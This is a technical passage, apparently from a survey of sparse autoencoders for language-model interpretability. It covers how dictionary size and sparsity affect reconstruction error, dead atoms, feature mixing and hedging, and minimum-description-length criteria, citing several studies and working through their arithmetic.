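### PCA and sparse autoencoders with 64 coefficients each

Real activations don't come with a known list of concepts, so the advantage of a sparse dictionary has to be measured. A fair test gives the dictionary and the method it is compared with the same number of active coefficients. Delisle and Tan ran this test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on the middle layers of nine language models, using Wikipedia text. Their TopK SAEs had K = 4d and s = 64.

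The SAEs were compared with two versions of PCA. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 directions for every token. Adaptive PCA computes the coefficients on all the principal directions and keeps the 64 largest for each token. Adaptive PCA is therefore also a sparse dictionary, with about d perpendicular atoms. Keeping the largest coefficients is the best possible code for perpendicular atoms, so adaptive PCA's errors can't be due to a poor encoder.

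The errors below are FVUs that exclude the first principal component, which accounts for most of the variance in these models and would hide the differences. Both versions of PCA have 64 coefficients for the remaining variance. The standard SAE has 64 in total and must use some of them to reconstruct the first component. In the last column, the SAE receives the first component separately, so it can use all its coefficients for the remaining variance.

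| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE given the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
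| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In GPT-2, selecting principal components separately for each token (adaptive PCA) reduces the error from 0.54 to 0.36, and the SAE reduces it to 0.14. The three methods rank in the same order in all nine models. The standard SAE's error is 39% to 67% of adaptive PCA's. Qwen is at the upper end because its SAE uses many of its coefficients on the first component.

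Comparing adaptive PCA with the SAE doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having more atoms, because the SAE also replaces PCA's perpendicular directions, chosen for their variance, with directions trained for sparse codes. The comparison doesn't include an SAE with K = d, which would separate the two effects.

Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on GPT-2 (d = 768) at three dictionary sizes with s = 64. The median error was 0.176 with 1,536 atoms, 0.149 with 3,072 and 0.131 with 6,144. Halving the standard dictionary from 3,072 atoms to 1,536 raises the error by about 0.03, while the gap between adaptive PCA and the SAE is 0.22. Most of the SAE's advantage over adaptive PCA therefore seems to be present by K = 2d. The last doubling might have reduced the error more if all 6,144 atoms had been in use, but only about 4,850 were.

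Codes with the same number of active atoms can carry different amounts of information, because a code conveys which atoms are active as well as their weights. Recording a choice of 64 atoms out of 3,072 takes about 445 bits. Adaptive PCA's choice of 64 out of 767 takes about 313 bits, and fixed PCA has no choice to record. Each doubling of the dictionary size K adds roughly one bit per active atom. For this reason, Gao and colleagues caution against comparing errors directly across dictionary sizes. A larger dictionary allows the code to carry more information, so we should expect some reduction in error even if its atoms are no more meaningful.

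### How fast the error falls

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted a single formula to the results:

error = A(s)·K^(−α(s)) + B(s)

B(s) is the floor, the error that the formula predicts for an unlimited number of atoms. The other term is the reducible error, which shrinks as K grows. The exponent α(s) sets how quickly it shrinks, since doubling K multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−α). A(s) sets its overall size. With natural logarithms, the fitted values are

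A(s) = 0.61·s^0.26

α(s) = 0.017 + 0.042·ln s

B(s) = 0.27·s^(−0.085)

For s = 64, these give A = 1.79, α = 0.192 and B = 0.188. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms has a reducible error of 1.79 × 16,384^(−0.192) ≈ 0.278 and a total error of 0.466. Quadrupling K multiplies the reducible error by 4^(−0.192) ≈ 0.77, reducing it to 0.213, and lowers the total error by 14%, to 0.401.

| Active count s | Exponent α | Floor B | Error at K = 16,384 | Error at K = 65,536 | Reduction |
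|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 0.445 | 12% |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 14% |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.428 | 0.362 | 15% |

The exponent rises with s, so extra atoms help more when each input can use more of them, but the exponent is small throughout. At s = 64, halving the reducible error takes about 37 times as many atoms, and the floor makes up half of the total error at about 128,000 atoms. The next quadrupling, from 65,536 to 262,144 atoms, removes only 12% of the total error.

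The computation needed for training rises much faster than the error falls. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as K^0.65. Quadrupling K therefore takes about 2.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about four times as much computation if the encoder computes a value for every atom. Training then takes about ten times as much computation to reduce the error by 14%. They add that the token count can't grow more slowly than K forever, because each atom would end up with almost no data to learn from.

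The formula holds only when s is far below d, since reconstruction becomes trivial as s approaches d. Its values were also fitted to only one layer of one model. Gao and colleagues compared language models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, holding s fixed. The larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as K increased. A K that works for a small model is therefore likely to be too small for a larger one.

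### What the floor consists of

Gao and colleagues included a floor in the fitted curve because it made their fits substantially better. The lowest achievable error must still eventually approach zero as the dictionary grows, since a dictionary could have one atom per activation. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, on which an SAE improves so slowly that the curve seems to level off.

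Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an active count of about 60 and between 16,000 and a million atoms. Their fit was

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·K^(−0.317)

To see what the remaining error contains, they trained a linear map to predict each error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features and the SAE has no atoms for some of them, the error is roughly the projection of the activation onto the directions of the missing features, which a linear map can compute. An error that no linear map can predict is therefore less likely to consist of missing features.

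Across the SAEs studied, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. In the middle layers, the share of the activations' variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map could explain stayed roughly constant as K grew, at about 0.122 for layer 20. If both trends continue, adding atoms would remove only one of the error's three parts.

| Part of the error | K = 16,384 | K = 1,048,576 |
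|---|---|---|
| Features that a larger dictionary would add | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Linearly predictable, but remaining at any K | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Not linearly predictable | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.219 |

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs separately on each part of the error to check whether the unpredictable part differs from the rest. The SAEs trained on the unpredictable part had higher error and less interpretable atoms, which suggests that this part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search for better codes reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so the encoder is not the main cause. When they inserted reconstructions into the language model, both parts of the error damaged its predictions in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not harmless noise.

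More atoms don't help much with difficult inputs, either. Larger SAEs' errors on individual tokens were highly predictable from those of smaller SAEs, so large and small dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens.

The long-run figures are less reliable than the measurements. Only the total error and its unpredictable part are measured at each dictionary size. The split between missing features and the rest of the linear error depends on extrapolating the fitted curve to sizes that nobody has trained.

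Incomplete training could also make the curve flatten too early. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that Gemma Scope's developers trained dictionaries of up to 16,000 atoms on 4 billion tokens and those with a million atoms on 16 billion. If the number of tokens needed grows as K^0.65, as Gao and colleagues found, the largest dictionaries would have needed about 60 billion. Some of the apparent floor in Gemma Scope may therefore be error that longer training would remove.

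### Curved features can absorb atoms

So far, we have treated a feature as a single direction that is either present or absent. Some features may instead vary continuously along a curve or surface. For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle. Such features, called feature manifolds, affect how many atoms a dictionary can use.

A circle lies in a plane, so its SVD has rank two. Four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, reconstruct every point on it exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the dictionary has to cover the circle with atoms. With n evenly spaced atoms and the best weight for each point, the FVU is

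½·(1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n))

The reconstruction error is 18% for four atoms, 5% for eight and 0.6% for 24. Each extra atom reduces the error a little, although the data contain only one feature.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this behaviour in SAEs trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The penalty favours one well-aligned atom over two, because a point halfway between two perpendicular atoms needs weights that add up to 1.41, compared with a weight of 1 for an atom pointing straight at it. The SAEs therefore covered the circle with more and more atoms, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of atoms.

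Their theory treats training as a problem of dividing K atoms among the features. If feature i occurs on a fraction p_i of inputs and has n_i atoms, the loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = K

where L_i(n_i) is the loss on inputs that contain the feature. For an ordinary feature, the first atom removes nearly all of this loss and further atoms do nothing. The best plan is then to give one atom to each of the K most common features. If frequencies fall as i^(−(1+ρ)), where feature 1 is the most common, the total loss falls as K^(−ρ). This reproduces the power law seen in practice, and K atoms find K features.

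Curved features change the outcome if their loss falls slowly, as n^(−θ) when n atoms represent the feature. When θ is larger than ρ, the number of features found still grows in proportion to K. When θ is smaller than ρ, it grows only as K^((1+θ)/(1+ρ)), so the share of atoms that represent a new feature approaches zero. Adding another atom to a common curved feature then reduces the loss more than using it to represent a new, rare feature.

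Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which only the most common feature is curved. With ρ = 0.5 and a much smaller θ, a dictionary of 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. A short calculation shows how this happens. At the best allocation, the last atom on the curved feature is worth as much as the last ordinary feature found:

θ·n^(−(1+θ)) = i^(−(1+ρ))

where n is the number of atoms on the curved feature and i is the rank of the rarest feature found. If θ is 0.1, the solution is about 97 million atoms on the curved feature and 3.3 million features in total.

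It is an open question whether real SAEs behave like this. The model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each atom helps reconstruct only one feature, and real dictionaries violate both assumptions. The result also depends on the shape of the feature. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped covering the surface with atoms and the loss levelled off early. They consider this shape plausible for real features, but they do not know how often features occur in actual networks or what shapes they have.

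The error curve alone isn't enough for choosing K, because a steady fall in error may mean that the dictionary is finding new concepts or that it is dividing a few common ones more finely. A large group of atoms that point in almost the same direction is one warning sign of this finer division.

### Intrinsic dimension as an alternative to rank

A circle has an SVD rank of two, but a point on it can move only along the curve. The intrinsic dimension, D, is the number of independent ways the data can vary locally. It can be far smaller than the SVD rank when the data lie on a curved surface, so it is a natural candidate to replace rank as a guide to K.

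A common estimator of the activations' intrinsic dimension, D, uses the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours. If the data fill D dimensions evenly at small scales, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller averages 1/D. This estimate does not require a trained dictionary.

A covering argument shows how D determines the rate at which error falls as K grows. Suppose s = 1 and every active atom has a fixed weight, as in k-means. The number of atoms K needed to put one within distance h of every point grows as h^(−D). The squared error is proportional to h², so it falls as K^(−2/D). In one dimension, doubling K divides the error by four, which matches the circle at large n. In 20 dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many atoms.

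Gaussian noise fits this pattern because it varies in every dimension. Zaher and colleagues recount that Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise and found an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. The covering argument gives an even lower exponent for noise, 2/768 ≈ 0.003, because it leaves out the benefit of combining several atoms.

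Zaher and colleagues tested the connection on all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the main activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which cover 68 layers. For each layer, they measured how steeply the error falls with K at s = 50, and estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations. They measured curvature by how much worse a flat approximation fits a point's 200 nearest neighbours than its 30 nearest.

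Both quantities change smoothly from one layer to the next, so they could appear related only because both vary with depth. The researchers therefore held out a quarter of the layers at a time, along with their immediate neighbours, and predicted the steepness there from the remaining layers. The table gives the share of variance each prediction explained. A negative value means the prediction did worse than always guessing the average.

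| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (cubic curve) | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Intrinsic dimension does better than depth, but it is a weak guide by itself. Adding curvature makes the predictions much more accurate.

Most layers have only two common dictionary sizes, however, so the measured slope depends on both the exponent and the floor. In the fit by Engels and colleagues, the exponent is 0.317, but a straight line on logarithmic axes between 16,384 and 131,072 atoms has a slope of only 0.10 because the floor makes up most of the error. A higher floor therefore makes a layer's exponent look smaller.

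To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and varying curvature. They trained SAEs with s = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 atoms on each surface. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as atoms were added, and curvature explained 9%. For the error at 4,096 atoms, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

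The cut-off at seven dimensions comes from counting directions. A D-dimensional surface extends in D directions and can bend into as many as D(D+1)/2 more. The s active atoms can cover all of these if D + D(D+1)/2 is at most s. With s = 32, this works up to D = 6, which needs 27 atoms, while D = 7 needs 35. In the Gemma layers where the researchers could fit a floor, D is between about 15 and 26, and even D = 15 would need 135 active atoms.

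Zaher and colleagues conclude that bending leaves an error that falls very slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train. They also make the stronger argument that no number of atoms can remove this error, which can't be literally true because a dictionary with one atom per point would have no error.

The results for real activations only partly match those of the artificial experiment. Six Gemma layers have enough dictionary sizes to estimate the floor separately, and within each model the floor is higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension are higher. But the exponent is almost the same at all three 2B layers, between 0.38 and 0.40, although their intrinsic dimensions differ. In the 9B model, though, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension has the smallest exponent. The covering formula isn't accurate enough to predict the exponents, since it gives values of about 0.08 to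 0.13 for surfaces with 15 to 26 dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension also doesn't determine the number of concepts. If the weight of the active atom varies between inputs in the example with 1,000 atoms in 100 dimensions, the activations lie on 1,000 separate one-dimensional rays. The intrinsic dimension is one, and it would still be one with 10,000 atoms. More generally, if each input combines s atoms with freely varying weights, and s is less than d, the data locally have s dimensions, regardless of the number of atoms in the dictionary. An estimate of intrinsic dimension is therefore closer to a measure of the number of atoms active per input than of K.

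Its narrower practical use is to indicate, together with curvature, at which layers a larger dictionary will reduce the error most, provided that someone has already trained dictionaries on similar layers. Zaher and colleagues used both measures to fit a formula to the 2B model, and it explained 93% of the variation in steepness across the layers of the 9B model. However, the two models belong to the same family and their dictionaries come from the same collection. For a single layer, training a few small dictionaries with the same s is more direct. Two sizes give the local slope, and at least three are needed to separate the exponent from the floor.

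## Setting sparsity together with dictionary size

The active count s is fixed in the previous section's error curves while K grows. A larger dictionary can also reach the same error with fewer active atoms per input. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, raising K from 16,384 to 65,536 at s = 64 lowers the error by 14%. With the same increase in K, s could instead fall to about 24 without changing the error.

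A choice of dictionary size K means little until the sparsity s is known, and comparing two dictionary sizes at the same s is only one of several ways to compare them.

### Larger dictionaries have rarer atoms

An atom's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it has a non-zero weight. The firing rates of all K atoms sum to the active count s, so the average firing rate is s/K. With s = 64, an average atom is active on one input in 256 when K is 16,384, and on one in 1,024 when K is 65,536.

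Atoms that activate less often have less training data. In a TopK dictionary, training updates an atom only on inputs where its activation is among the s largest, so an atom that never ranks that high never changes. Such atoms are called dead, and adding more atoms at the same s makes them more likely.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured this over a wide range of K. They study text-to-image models and decompose gradients rather than activations. Each gradient shows how to change the model's internal representation of a word so that one generated picture becomes more like another. For the word "monster", they trained TopK dictionaries with s = 32 on 50,000 gradients of 2,048 dimensions and counted the atoms that were active on at least one gradient. The last column below is 50,000 × 32 / K.

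| Dictionary size K | Atoms in use | Share in use | Average uses per atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | 781 |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | 391 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 195 |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | 98 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | 49 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 24 |

The number of atoms in use grows roughly with the square root of the dictionary size K. The last doubling of K adds 32,768 atoms, but the number in use rises by only 2,705. Skierś and colleagues chose K = 2,048 for their other experiments because it leaves the fewest atoms unused.

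That is a reasonable choice for saving computation, but the sweep doesn't show that 2,048 atoms are enough. The number of atoms in use was still rising at the largest dictionary size, and Skierś and colleagues don't report how the error changed or whether the additional atoms were meaningful. The data are also unusually limited, covering one word and providing fewer training gradients than the largest dictionary has atoms.

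The training method also affects how many atoms die. Their loss has no term for reviving dead atoms. A common remedy is to train the dead atoms to reconstruct the error left by the other atoms, which gives them a gradient even though TopK never selects them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports no dead atoms for a TopK dictionary of the language model Pythia-160M with s = 32 and at least four times as many atoms as dimensions. A large share of dead atoms can therefore mean that K is too large for s and the data, or that the training needs fixing.

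A dictionary with no dead atoms can still be poor. In the same comparison, the MP-SAE variant had no dead atoms but 874 duplicates, which left only 72% of its atoms usable.

### Too few active atoms

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that s has a correct value, and that a dictionary with the wrong s learns the wrong atoms. Researchers usually treat s as a matter of preference, choosing a lower s for simpler codes or a higher s for better reconstructions.

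Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence comes from artificial data with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The features range from common to rare, their occurrences are correlated, and each input contains 11 of them on average. They trained dictionaries with K = 50 on these data. With s = 11, the atoms matched the features exactly. With s = 5, every atom was a mixture of several features. With s = 18, some atoms were mixtures, but many were still correct.

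Choosing between dictionaries by reconstruction error can lead to rejecting the correct one. At s = 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the 50 correct atoms, also limited to five atoms per input, had an error of 4.88.

A smaller example from the same work shows why mixing features in one atom can reduce the error. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only f₁, 40% contain both, and 20% contain neither. The dictionary has two atoms but can use only one per input. If the atoms are f₁ and f₂, the reconstruction misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first atom instead points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the error when f₁ is alone rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error when both are present falls from 1 to 0.08, so the average falls to 0.15.

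In this example f₂ never occurs alone, so the second atom goes unused. If the atoms point along f₁ and f₁ + f₂ instead, the error is zero, but the dictionary has an atom for the combination and none for f₂ itself. A low s encourages the dictionary to give combinations their own atoms, and a larger K provides more atoms for them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general result for perpendicular features and a simple TopK encoder without biases. If some inputs contain more features than the dictionary can use, it is always possible to lower the average error by tilting a correct atom slightly towards an omitted feature. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

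On a strict reading, this is a problem for plain TopK even when s equals the average number of features per input, because some inputs contain more features than average. The experiments mostly use BatchTopK, which can assign more atoms to those inputs.

The proof doesn't explain all the experimental results. In a test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set s slightly too low and varied the correlation between one feature and the other four. The atoms for the other four gained a positive component of that feature when the correlation was positive, a negative component when it was negative, and none when it was zero. The proof predicts a positive component in all three cases, since the features sometimes occur together and their strengths are positive. The biases may account for the difference, because only the experiments include them.

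Negative components could make atoms particularly confusing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an atom for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

The damage from a low s can also be hard to undo, so a search for s should start high. A dictionary trained with s gradually lowered from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, but when s started at 2 and was raised to 11, many atoms remained wrong.

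### The right s depends on K

A dictionary with fewer atoms than features can represent only some of the features, so fewer of its atoms should be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with 25 atoms on the data with 50 features. The best use of 25 atoms is to represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average. The trained atoms were indeed closest to single features when s was near 7.6, although they still contained traces of the missing features. (This second kind of mixing, known as hedging, comes from a K that is too small.)

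So s should rise from 7.6 to 11 as K doubles from 25 to 50. The experiment was meant to find the s at which each atom represents one feature, and a larger dictionary has more features to represent. The scaling formula instead gives the s that keeps the error constant, and for that purpose a larger K allows a smaller s.

The increase may be small for large dictionaries, because the added features are rare. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−1.5), one of the cases that Michaud and colleagues simulated. The combined firing rate of the 65,536 most common features is then only 0.3% higher than that of the 16,384 most common. If frequencies fall more slowly with rank, the difference is larger.

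In a sweep over K, one fixed s can be too high for the smallest dictionaries and too low for the largest. This would make the large dictionaries' atoms look worse than they would with a better s, which is a reason to vary s at each K.

### A test based on the angles between atoms

On real activations nobody knows how many features are present, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. For every pair of atoms, they compute the cosine of the angle between them, ignore its sign, and average over all pairs:

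c_dec = average of |cos(v_i, v_j)| over all pairs i < j

If many atoms contain a bit of the same feature, they point in more similar directions. For example, if the correct atoms are perpendicular and each mixed atom gets a component of 0.3 along one shared feature, the cosine between any two mixed atoms is 0.3² = 0.09 instead of zero. One can test for this by training dictionaries with different values of s at the same K and looking for the lowest c_dec.

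On the artificial data, the value was lowest at the correct s, both for 50 atoms (s = 11) and for 25 (s = 7.6). The minimum stayed close to the correct s when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap.

The results are less clear on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 32,768 atoms on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In layer 7 of Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply as s became small, but was almost flat over a wide range of larger s that included the minimum.

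In both models, the curve has an elbow at about s = 200 and rises steeply below that, and sparse probes were most accurate near the same value. This agreement is encouraging, but it requires changing the rule from choosing the curve's lowest point to choosing its elbow. Without the probe results, it would be hard to know which rule to use for Gemma.

The type of SAE also matters. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At s = 750, the BatchTopK atoms seemed to fall into two groups, with some closer to single features than at s = 200 and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that s can be too low for some atoms and too high for others at the same time. JumpReLU probably does better because each atom has its own threshold.

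They conclude that the right s for layer 12 is around 200 to 250, while most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed have an s below 100. They also say that c_dec is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one, and I think it should be used that way. The main sweep covers only one dictionary size, so it doesn't show whether the best s rises with K in language models as it does in the artificial data.

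### Counting the bits in a code

Another way to choose K and s together is to minimize the total number of bits needed to describe the activations and the model itself. This is the minimum description length (MDL) principle. A larger dictionary can give shorter codes because fewer atoms are active, but each active atom takes more bits to identify.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. Imagine sending someone the activations by sending the dictionary once and then a code for each input. The full message has four parts:

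- which atoms are active, which takes about s·log₂(eK/s) bits per input, where e ≈ 2.718
- the weights of the active atoms, which take s·w bits per input if each weight has w bits
- the residual, x − x̂, if the receiver needs more accuracy than the reconstruction provides
- the dictionary, which takes K·d·w′ bits in total if each entry of an atom has w′ bits

The formula for the bits needed to identify the active atoms comes from counting the ways to choose s atoms out of K, and it slightly overstates the exact number. With K = 16,384, s = 64 and 8-bit weights, identifying the atoms takes 64 × log₂(2.718 × 256) ≈ 604 bits and the weights take 512. Raising K to 65,536 with s unchanged adds two bits per active atom, or 128 bits per input.

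| | K = 16,384, s = 64 | K = 65,536, s = 64 | K = 65,536, s = 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the active atoms | 604 | 732 | 662 |
| Weights | 512 | 512 | 456 |
| Total bits per input | 1,116 | 1,244 | 1,118 |

At equal error, the larger dictionary matches the smaller one on this measure when s falls to about 57. Quadrupling K is therefore worthwhile by this measure if it removes at least 11% of the active atoms. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a looser formula, s·(w + log₂K), which gives a threshold of s = 58.7.

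Their procedure is to set an acceptable error, train dictionaries with different K and s that all meet it, and pick the one with the shortest codes. They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. In large dictionaries with a very low s, the atoms looked like whole digits from the dataset. In small dictionaries with a high s, they looked like small fragments or PCA directions. The dictionary with the shortest codes was between these extremes, and its atoms resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

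The strokes are a sensible result, but they come from one small dataset and were judged the best atoms by eye. Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the number of dead atoms and the description length began to rise at about the same K, but they didn't test this systematically.

MDL can also penalise atoms that represent combinations of features, even when a sparsity measure would reward them. In the earlier example, 40% of inputs contain f₁ alone and 40% contain both features. Separate atoms for f₁ and f₂ give an s of 1.2, while atoms for f₁ and f₁ + f₂ give an s of 0.8. If each atom is either on or off and has its own code, the separate atoms take 1.69 bits per input and the other pair takes 1.94, so MDL favours the separate atoms despite their higher s.

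The result changes when the features nearly always occur together. If 20% of inputs contain both features, 2% contain only the first, and 2% contain only the second, two separate atoms take 1.52 bits. Adding a third atom for the combination reduces this to 1.00 bit. The extra atom is therefore worth adding when the features are correlated strongly enough, as they are here.

### Where the bit count goes wrong

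For language models, the number of bits needed to identify the active atoms may be too small to limit K. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, s can fall to 24 at K = 65,536, far below the break-even point of 57. The table continues the calculation at the same error, with 8-bit weights.

| Dictionary size K | Active count s | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 64 | 1,116 |
| 65,536 | 24 | 501 |
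| 262,144 | 13 | 309 |
| 1,048,576 | 8 | 212 |

The code keeps getting shorter. The formula may not hold at such low values of s, but if it is roughly right, MDL favors very large dictionaries with few active atoms. The angle test gave an s of about 200 for Gemma and Llama. The two results come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the angle test clearly favors a larger s than MDL does.

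Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary doesn't stop this trend either when there is plenty of data. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because every input shares one dictionary. With 500 million activations of 768 dimensions, storing a million atoms at 8 bits per entry adds only 13 bits per input.

It is a mistake to ignore the bits needed to store the dictionary when K grows with the data. A dictionary could memorise all 500 million activations by using one atom for each. Each code would then need only 29 bits to identify its atom, but the dictionary would take more than 6,000 bits per activation, because each atom is used only once. Counting those bits rules out memorisation, as does measuring the error on new data.

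Ayonrinde and colleagues try to rule it out by code length instead. They estimate 1,405 bits per token for a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 atoms and s = 65, and 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. A reader of the online version of *Interpretability as Compression* questioned the second figure, which multiplies the bits for identifying the atom by the 7 bits for its weight. The paper's own formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The GPT-2 dictionary's code is still shorter, but by much less. The comparison also assigns an atom to every possible sequence, although a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

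With little data, the dictionary can take up most of the bits. In the largest dictionary for "monster", storing 65,536 atoms at 8 bits per entry would take about 21,500 bits per gradient, more than the 16,384 bits needed to send each gradient directly. Counting only the 9,228 atoms in use lowers this to about 3,000 bits. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea during training by penalizing each atom that is used at all.

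The formula for identifying atoms treats every set of s atoms as equally likely, but common atoms can have shorter codes than rare ones, and a dead atom needs no code. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore compute the bits from each atom's actual distribution of weights when they compare dictionaries. This calculation still treats the atoms as independent. If atoms always came in pairs, for instance, choosing 32 pairs out of 8,192 would take 302 bits, half as many as choosing 64 atoms out of 16,384. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) examines dictionaries with grouped atoms for image models and finds that groups of two to four atoms give the shortest descriptions.

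The requirement of equal error causes more trouble in practice, because changing s at a fixed K changes the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL in this form therefore can't choose s for a given K. It can only compare pairs of K and s that reach the same error, and finding those pairs requires training many dictionaries. *Standard SAEs might be incoherent* proposes MDL to make the choice of explanation well defined, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

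Counting the bits needed to send the residual would allow dictionaries with different errors to be compared. If the residual resembles Gaussian noise of equal size in every dimension, and the receiver needs it at a fixed fine precision, lowering the error from E₁ to E₂ saves about (d/2)·log₂(E₁/E₂) bits. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms at s = 64 lowers the error in Gao and colleagues' formula from 0.466 to 0.401. This saves 83 bits if d = 768 and 444 bits if d = 4,096, but identifying the atoms takes 128 more bits. The larger dictionary therefore increases the total at d = 768 and reduces it at d = 4,096. The calculation also treats all of the residual as worth sending, including any noise.

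With a loose error target, MDL can select the wrong atoms. In the artificial data with 50 features, the dictionary of mixed atoms meets a mean squared error target of 2.73 with s = 5. The correct dictionary has an error of 4.88 at s = 5, so it needs more active atoms and a longer code to meet the same target. The correct dictionary meets a target close to zero at s = 11, while the mixed one at s = 5 does not. Real SAEs leave substantial error at any practical size, so the target can't be that strict, and a short description alone doesn't show that the atoms are right.

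## How concepts merge and split as the dictionary grows

The atom that matches a concept such as "starts with S" changes with K, though the language model may represent the concept the same way regardless of the dictionary. When K is small, the atom also contains parts of other concepts, and when K is large, it can split into special cases or stop responding to some of the words it should cover. These changes often lower the error or the active count, so researchers can't rely on either measure to detect them.

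### Too few atoms: hedging

Setting s too low can mix several features into one atom. Setting K too low has a similar effect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Their simplest model has only one atom.

Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose f₂ occurs only together with f₁, as "labrador" implies "dog". In one of their cases, 30% of inputs contain f₁ alone, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. Point the atom at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, and let its weight be its inner product with the input. The squared error is sin²θ when f₁ is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present, so the average is

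0.3·sin²θ + 0.1·(1 − sin 2θ)

An atom pointing along f₁ (θ = 0) has an average error of 0.1. The minimum is 0.07, at about 17°, where the atom is 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂. The tilt raises the error on f₁ alone from 0 to 0.08 but lowers the error on the combination from 1 to 0.45.

Some mixing lowers the total squared error, however rare the combination is. Tilting the atom by a small angle θ, in radians, raises the error on f₁ alone by about θ² and lowers the error on the combination by about 2θ, so the reduction is larger overall when θ is small enough. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this. Because f₂ never occurs without f₁, the mixed atom is active on the same inputs as before.

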